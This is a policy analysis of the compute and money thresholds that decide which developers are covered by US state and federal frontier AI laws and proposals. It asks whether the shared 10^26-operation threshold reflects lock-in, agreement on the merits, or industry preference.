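| Start-up: model of 2 × 10^26, revenue of $30 million a year, AI spending of $250 million a year | Basic duties | Basic duties | None |
| Laboratory with no sales: model of 3 × 10^26, AI spending of $1.5 billion a year | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Laboratory with few sales: model of 3 × 10^26, revenue of $20 million a year, AI spending of $600 million a year | Basic duties | Heavier duties | None |
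| Conglomerate: model of 1.2 × 10^26, revenue of $10 billion a year ($50 million from AI), AI spending of $200 million a year | Heavier duties | Basic duties | None |
| AI company with smaller models: largest model of 5 × 10^25, AI revenue of $2 billion a year, AI spending of $3 billion a year | None | None | Full duties |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework treat all five differently. These are edge cases, but they include the well-funded newcomers that legislators have found hardest to classify. A leading laboratory with billions in AI revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have the heavier duties under all three tests.

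Anthropic recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. It wants any power to write rules to come with safeguards against "overbroad discretion", and it does not restrict the agency to raising the thresholds. Anthropic also accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

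### Anthropic's draft bill and David Sacks' objection

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that company representatives had been showing the bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework.

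The bill's compute threshold is very probably 10^25, though the evidence is indirect. News accounts of the bill focus on when the government could block a model and do not give a number. The number comes from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who attacked it in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" the day after Politico's report. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. The same number appears in the framework on which Anthropic based the bill.

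Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. On 30 November, he argued that the cutoff would impose costs that smaller firms and independent developers could absorb less easily than larger rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

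Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer identifies frontier models. Dozens of models had passed it by mid-2025, and a training run of that size cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices. A law that used this threshold alone would cover many start-ups.

The framework combines the compute threshold with a money test. A start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in annual AI research spending would have no duties, whatever it trained. If the bill has the same test, Sacks' warning about small firms and independent developers is wrong. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the test to the framework, which leaves some doubt about whether the bill includes it.

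A better version of the objection is that the framework could eventually cover companies far from the frontier. As training gets cheaper, an established software company with $600 million in sales of AI features could easily afford to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, even if the model was far behind the best ones. That company would then have the same duties as a frontier laboratory. A threshold of 10^26 would delay this. The annual review could correct it, but only if the review led to a higher threshold.

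The bill may be weaker than the framework on this point. The newsletter article *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill's rulemaking provisions "almost nonexistent" and those in the FRONTIER Act "very strong". He added that limiting official discretion might make sense for someone who did not trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse such powers. Anthropic has some reason for that distrust. CNA reports that the government banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

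Anthropic does not appear to have answered Sacks on the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to other critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He addressed criticisms about state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the proposal reflected the summer's security incidents. He defended the harm level by saying it came directly from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider it.

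### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, in early June 2026. FedScoop, a government technology news site, describes it as asking for early access to AI models so that the government can oversee them.

Published accounts of the order mention no compute threshold. According to Transformer, the order relies on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. Developers cannot apply a secret test to their own models, so an official presumably has to decide which models qualify and tell the companies.

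Like President Biden's Executive Order 14110, President Trump's order aims to give the federal government an early look at the most powerful models. Biden's order required reports from any company above a published compute threshold, while Trump's requests access based on a test that the public can't see.

If the government is worried about cyberattacks, a capability test lets it look for models that are good at carrying them out, including models trained with far less than 10^26 operations. Officials can also change a classified threshold quickly, with no public comment period or vote. But outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is set at the right level, and a developer cannot plan for it before training. These drawbacks are tolerable when the government is only asking for access, but they would be much more serious in a law with fines, because a company could break the law without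 any way of knowing that it applied.

### How pre-emption would change who has duties

Every federal proposal to pre-empt (override) the state frontier AI laws also affects their scoping tests, because a developer that does not meet the federal test for coverage could lose its state duties without gaining federal ones.

The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its pre-emption so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written. If the draft had displaced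 the state laws, start-ups below its revenue floor would have had no frontier duties under state or federal law.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this particular loss because its lowest tier covers the same group as the states' basic tier. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, section 9 stops states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law section 9 targets.

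These subjects define the scope of Section 9, and the summary does not limit the section to developers above the federal thresholds. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer whose model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would lose its federal duties, and states might be unable to impose their own. A state that wanted to cover efficient models below 10^26 could face the same obstacle. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but its wording would let only Congress widen the test.

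New state laws are most directly at risk. In September 2026, Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating AI safety provisions, which Anthropic supported, in a conference committee. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the provisions and suggested a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill.

Anthropic's position on pre-emption changed during the year. The June framework advised Congress to pre-empt state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions Congress had expressly taken over. The October draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's original RAISE Act, argued that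 the draft failed Anthropic's own condition because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the language to fit the framework better.

If the draft uses the framework's scoping test, overriding the state rules would free small frontier developers from most of the basic duties they now have. The start-up in the table, with a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations and revenue of $30 million a year, would no longer have to publish a transparency report or report incidents. The bill would probably relieve companies like this one, even with a compute threshold ten times lower, although Sacks expected it to burden them.

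On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Under such a law, states could keep their basic tier and cover developers that the federal test left out.

### The position in December 2026

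The executive order is the only one of the four departures from the state laws' test that has legal effect. The FRONTIER Act has not passed Congress and will lapse if it does not pass before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, and there is no sign that a member of Congress has introduced it.

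Some competing proposals may use other tests. Semafor reported that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on a bipartisan bill whose text was still private in September. By contrast, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the approach in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

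Amodei's latest proposal depends more on capabilities than the June framework did. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". One rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Another would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety. News accounts give no compute threshold for either rule, and both would need a way to measure what a model can do.

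## Whether shared numbers make a different test harder to adopt

Three states and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have all used 10^26 operations, a number that the Biden administration chose as a stopgap and that fits the technology less well each year. One possible explanation is lock-in, in which an early choice persists because leaving it has become costly, even if a better choice exists. Applied to compute thresholds, the argument has four premises:

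1. The drafters of later laws took their numbers from earlier ones.
2. A regulator that adopts a different test pays for it. Firms have more compliance work, the regulator loses the use of shared guidance, and critics accuse it of creating a patchwork or overreaching.
3. This price rises with each jurisdiction that adopts the shared test.
4. The price is higher than the gain from a better test, so no regulator moves first.

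The argument depends on all four. Copying would explain why the numbers match, but not why a regulator would keep a number it now thinks is wrong.

Few people have argued for or against lock-in of these thresholds, and no published work appears to make the whole case. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice. They warn that governments that act too early risk "entrenching ineffective policies" and expect California's first choices, including which companies to cover, to shape its approach for years. But they are concerned with how a state's own early choices affect its later ones, rather than how sharing a number with other states does.

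Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) described 10^26 as having already "emerged as a standard" and predicted that early steps towards an international regime would create pressure to harmonise standards. Belfield welcomed this and expected the threshold to rise over time. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal commentary, raises nearly the opposite concern to lock-in, that definitions based on operations may not last because training keeps getting more efficient.

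### Where the numbers came from

The evidence of copying is strong for the American laws. New York and Illinois repeated SB 53's wording, and SB 53's compute threshold goes back to Biden's executive order through SB 1047. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, SB 1047 also used the order's figure for the speed of a data centre's network. California's drafters would probably not have matched both figures if they had worked out the right levels independently.

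*Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, says the order's threshold is the reference point for most state bills and was a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act. The second claim is weaker support for the premise, because the negotiators may have started from the American figure but chose one ten times lower.

The main alternative explanation to copying is what CSIS calls "coevolution", in which the same people and companies helped shape several texts at about the same time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and vice-chaired another of the code's working groups. State legislators also coordinated with one another.

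Coevolution explains the duties in these texts better than it explains the numbers. CSIS itself finds the frameworks agree on how to govern a model, for example by assessing its risks and publishing a safety framework, but disagree on which models to govern. The EU and California shared advisers but set different thresholds, and the report Bommasani co-wrote advised against using compute alone.

Legislators don't always copy the shared compute thresholds. According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 measures spending instead of operations. It would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one model and more than $100 million for all its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim was to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million. The bill was not close to passing in June 2026, and CSIS thinks legislators could drop its coverage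 of cheap models, as New York's legislators did with their bill.

The premise therefore holds for the American laws that have passed, but for the EU only in the loose sense that negotiators knew of the American threshold.

### What a regulator pays for a different test

A firm calculates a model's training compute once and can then compare the total with any threshold. If the total is 3 × 10^26, the model is above 10^25 and 10^26 but below 5 × 10^26. A regulator that changes only the number therefore adds almost no work to finding out who is covered.

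A new kind of test adds more compliance work than a new compute threshold does. A capability test requires the firm to run experiments, and a spending test requires it to separate AI development costs from its other costs. Even a different rule on synthetic data could require the firm to calculate a second compute total. The cost of compliance is therefore a better reason to keep measuring compute than to keep the threshold at 10^26 operations.

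But working out who is covered is a small part of the work of complying. New York gave firms 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and Illinois added a yearly audit. Either change makes more work for a large developer than a second threshold would, but the extra work didn't deter either state.

Shared guidance matters more in principle. If New York's new office decided what counts as a "material modification", officials in Illinois could use the decision because their law uses the same phrase. But there is little guidance to share at the moment. The only detailed counting rules are the European Commission's, and most of them would be just as useful with a different threshold. For example, whether to count discarded synthetic data doesn't depend on where the threshold is.

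In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the OpenAI blueprint of the same name, Khan (2026) writes that the existing state laws, the EU code and the voluntary commitments "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats", and that combining them into one federal framework would therefore be a substantial project. This overstates the differences among the three state laws, whose definitions nearly match, but it is right about the wider group. A regulator that adopted a different test now would not be disrupting a settled practice.

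The political obstacle to adopting a different test is easier to see. Axios reports that before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, lobbyists for technology companies argued that state bills should be uniform to give the industry certainty. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs made the same case in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), urging states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and warning that "policy creep" would produce a patchwork.

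The federal government has added to the pressure. According to CSIS, President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

These complaints are mostly about duties, though. Lehane says states should align on a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits, but he does not mention the threshold. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy* reports that OpenAI also endorsed an Illinois bill that would make developers submit to audits, which neither California nor New York required. And Trump's order targets burdensome state laws, but a law can be burdensome without differing from other states' laws.

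A state that raised its threshold to 10^27 would create as much inconsistency between laws as one that lowered it to 10^25, but a trade group seems very unlikely to object to the higher threshold. A regulator that adopts a stricter test does face political resistance, but it would probably face much of that resistance even if no two laws used the same number.

### Whether each adopter raises the price

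The more states use a test, the more conspicuous it is when another state departs from it. Lehane says states are building a de facto national standard "step by step", and he expects their agreement to make it easier for Congress to adopt the same approach. If he is right, each new law that uses the shared test strengthens the case for it.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to take federal and international thresholds into account when it recommends changes. This can help keep a number in place while others use it, but it can also lead to a change if Congress adopts a different one.

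The compliance cost depends on how many different tests there are, not on how many jurisdictions use each one. If three states use 10^26 and a fourth chooses 5 × 10^25, firms have two numbers to check. They would still have two if 30 states, rather than three, used 10^26.

Firms already deal with two tests. The EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began to apply in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect the following January with a threshold of 10^26. The industry statements above contain no complaints about the difference. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the three state laws "align with international approaches".

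Coordinated change does get harder with each state that adopts the number. To change it and stay aligned, three states would need three new statutes, and ten states would need ten. This is an obstacle for a state that cares more about matching its neighbours than about having the best test, but less of one for Congress, which could replace all the state definitions at once.

Shared thresholds have had little time to make a different test harder to adopt. As of December 2026, only one of the three state laws, California's, is in force.

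### Whether the price outweighs the gain

Regulators are locked in to a threshold only if a better test exists and they decline to adopt it, and it isn't clear that one exists. Raising or lowering the number reduces one kind of error but increases another, and the evidence so far is clearer about what is wrong with a fixed number than about what should replace it. If a legislator keeps 10^26 because the alternatives look no better, that is caution rather than lock-in.

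A threshold can also stay the same for simpler reasons. A statute remains in force until the legislature amends it, whether or not another state has a similar one. The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 since the AI Act became law in 2024, although none of the American laws uses that number and the Commission can change it without new legislation. It should have been the easiest to change if sharing were what kept thresholds in place.

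California's choice of 10^26 in 2025 is also hard to explain by the difficulty of departing from a threshold already in use. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September, no American law in force used 10^26, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 was already in effect. A legislature that mainly wanted to spare firms a second test would have chosen 10^25.

Compute thresholds had also lost some political support by then. Transformer wrote in the autumn of 2024 that they seemed to be "falling out of favour", after Newsom questioned whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's risks. Senator Wiener still kept the number from his vetoed bill in a later one, which Newsom signed. Familiarity with the number, or a belief that it was about right, explains this better than a fear of differing from other laws.

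Michigan's bill, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all depart from SB 53's test, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 appears to use no compute threshold. But the order only asks companies for access to their models, and the others are proposals, where using a different test is much easier than in a law that a state has to enforce. No state has yet enacted a frontier AI law with a different test since SB 53, and enacted state laws are the most important evidence of whether shared numbers make a different test harder to adopt.

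### Why lowering a threshold costs more than raising one

No study appears to have measured what happens when one jurisdiction changes a shared threshold. The analysis below is inferred from how the thresholds relate to each other.

If two laws count operations in the same way, every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. In Epoch AI's count of June 2025, 31 of the 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 were below 10^26. Different counting rules can change this ordering for models near a threshold, but they will seldom matter when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

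Because the thresholds are nested, a state's own threshold makes the most difference to a developer when no other state has a lower one. Suppose three states set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. Complying with the first state's law costs a developer $1 million a year, and each further state with nearly identical rules adds $100,000. These amounts are invented, but complying in the second and third states should cost less because the developer can reuse most of its work. Two developers operate in all three states and nowhere else. The smaller developer's largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and the larger developer's took 5 × 10^26.

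| What the states do | Yearly cost to the smaller developer | Yearly cost to the larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| All three use 10^26 | None | $1.2 million |
| One lowers its threshold to 10^25 | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| A second one follows | $1.1 million | $1.2 million |
| One raises its threshold to 10^27 instead | None | $1.1 million |
| All three raise their thresholds to 10^27 | None | None |

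The first state to lower its threshold imposes $1 million in costs on a firm that no other law binds. That firm has a strong reason to fight the change, and it can truthfully say that this one state is responsible for the whole burden. If a state instead raises its threshold first, the larger developer saves only $100,000, because the other two states' laws still bind it. The developer would have little reason to lobby for this, and the state would give up its own right to receive the developer's incident reports.

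A shared number can persist even if nobody thinks it is right, because a state acting alone gains little by raising the number and faces concentrated opposition to lowering it.

This also gives some support to the claim that each adopter makes departure harder when a state wants to raise its threshold. If only one state had the law, raising the threshold would save the larger developer $1 million. If three states had it and one raised its threshold, the developer would save $100,000. The number of adopters doesn't matter when the first state lowers its threshold, because the smaller developer pays $1 million either way.

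This kind of lock-in would be fragile, though. Once one state has lowered its threshold, the next state to do so adds only $100,000 to the smaller developer's costs and should meet much less resistance. SB 53 followed a similar pattern. Wiener needed two attempts and a long fight with the industry to pass a frontier AI law, and then two more states used his definitions within a year.

Three complications change the result:

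- **The EU.** If the smaller developer also sells its model in the EU, it already has to evaluate the model and manage its risks, so a state that lowered its threshold to 10^25 would add less than $1 million. Going below 10^25 would bring in developers with no such duties anywhere, unless the Commission had designated their models. For an American legislature that wants a lower number, 10^25 is therefore the cheapest place to stop.
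- **Money tests.** If the lower threshold applies only to companies with high revenue or spending, it mostly adds smaller models from companies that the law already covers. This spares the developers with the most reason to object.
- **Pre-emption.** If a federal law prevents states from binding the larger developer, raising the federal threshold frees it completely. It would save the whole cost of complying and have a strong reason to ask for the change.

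The FRONTIER Act would create this situation because it overrides state rules and lets an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary otherwise favorable to the bill, proposes, among other changes, letting the official lower the threshold instead of raising it.

Thresholds also stop nesting when a regulator changes the metric. A capability test might cover a model trained with 10^24 operations and miss one trained with 10^26, so a firm could not infer its status under one law from its status under the other. This is another reason to expect regulators to change the compute threshold before they replace compute with another metric.

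### Agreement on the merits and industry preference

Legislators might use the same test because each has looked at the evidence and thinks it is the best one. If so, we would expect them to give reasons for the number, change it when the evidence changes, and agree with experts who are free to choose any test.

There is little sign that legislatures chose 10^26 operations because they agreed on its merits. Those that adopted it offered no calculation to show that danger begins there, and the EU chose a different number. Brundage and colleagues, who were proposing audits and had no need to match any law, defined the frontier by performance. Agreement on the merits better explains why so many legislators count operations at all, since a developer in any jurisdiction can estimate its compute before training.

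Industry preference is the other main rival explanation. Companies that operate in many jurisdictions want one set of rules and press legislators to provide it. If this is right, companies and trade groups would lobby wherever the texts converge, and they would resist stricter departures more than lighter ones. They would also care about duties at least as much as thresholds, and would readily accept a new threshold if it applied everywhere.

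CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", Congress would pass a law that pre-empts state rules on the same risks, but the company's blueprint names no compute threshold. It would require evaluations for "the most capable frontier models" and periodic outside assessments for developers above unspecified capability thresholds. OpenAI would probably have mentioned the 10^26 threshold if it were attached to it.

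If the shared number were causing lock-in, regulators would probably say that they prefer a different test but are keeping the shared one because others use it. Departures from the number should also become rarer as more jurisdictions adopt it.

Lock-in and industry preference overlap as explanations for why the number persists, because lobbying is one of the difficulties a regulator faces in departing from it. If the number persists only because companies like having one standard, it should change once they agree on another, whereas if it is locked in, existing laws should keep it in place even after companies agree to change it.

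### Four episodes

The table compares the three explanations with the four clearest occasions on which someone kept or departed from a shared test.

| Episode | Lock-in | Agreement on the merits | Industry preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York drops its cost test to match California | Fits in part, but only one state had the shared test | Poor fit, since the sponsors wanted the cost test | Best fit |
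| Illinois adopts the same definitions | Can't tell, because there is no sign that the legislature wanted a different test | Can't tell, because nobody seems to have argued for the number | Fits |
| The FRONTIER Act replaces the revenue test with tiers based on spending and revenue | Counts against it for the money test, but the bill keeps 10^26 | Fits for the money test | Fits, because the bill would set one national standard |
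| Anthropic proposes 10^25 | Counts against it | Fits in part, since Anthropic gives a reason but no calculation | Counts against a united industry view |

New York is the best evidence for lock-in, because it gave up its own test for a shared one. Governor Hochul treated California's text as her best offer, and the talks appeared to reach a stalemate, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors' lost cost test would have covered developers in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. Assembly member Bores said afterwards that some in the industry had called California's SB 53 the ceiling on AI safety, and that New York's final law proved it was "not the ceiling on AI safety". If his description is fair, some in the industry used California's law to argue against a different one.

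But California was the only state with such a law at the time, so a difficulty that grows with each adopter can't have played much part. Lobbyists wanted uniformity from the start, and the amendment also made the law less demanding. New York's original act already used 10^26, so the state didn't give up a different compute threshold. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which shows that a determined state could still differ from California on something that mattered to it.

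The Illinois case is less informative. According to Gizmodo, which cites Politico, OpenAI turned to Illinois after California and New York in its campaign for similar laws. This is consistent with industry preference as the explanation. It would also be consistent with lock-in if legislators had considered another test and rejected it as too costly, but there is no record that they did. A legislature that copies another state's definition without debate may only be trying to save drafting work.

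Obernolte and Trahan, by contrast, looked for a better financial test, adding a revenue floor in June and replacing it with spending tiers in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin defends the change on its merits, saying that a test tied to investment in AI research and development "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates".

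By then three states had enacted the $500 million revenue test, but the sponsors still replaced it in their bill. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a federal bill that displaces state rules reduces the patchwork instead of adding to it. The same press release promises developers "a single, clear national standard", which a fourth state with its own test could not offer. Proposing a different test has also required little of the sponsors so far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill's last action as its referral to two House committees on the day they introduced it.

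Anthropic's proposal is the only one of the four that changes the compute number, which shows that a leading developer doesn't regard 10^26 as settled. Its stated reason is the amount of training that dangerous models require, which is an argument on the merits. But Anthropic had little to lose by suggesting a lower number, because it is a large developer that would have duties at either one.

David Sacks objected that the 10^25 threshold would burden start-ups, not that it broke with the number in three state laws. His complaint is to be expected when a lower threshold reaches firms that no American law yet binds. He accused the framework of overreach even though its money test would exempt most of those firms.

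None of the four episodes involves a state that wanted a different compute threshold and gave it up because others used 10^26. California could be the first such case. Its Department of Technology may recommend a new number in the report due by 1 January 2027. If legislators agreed that the new number was better but kept 10^26 because New York and Illinois use it, that would be direct evidence of lock-in.
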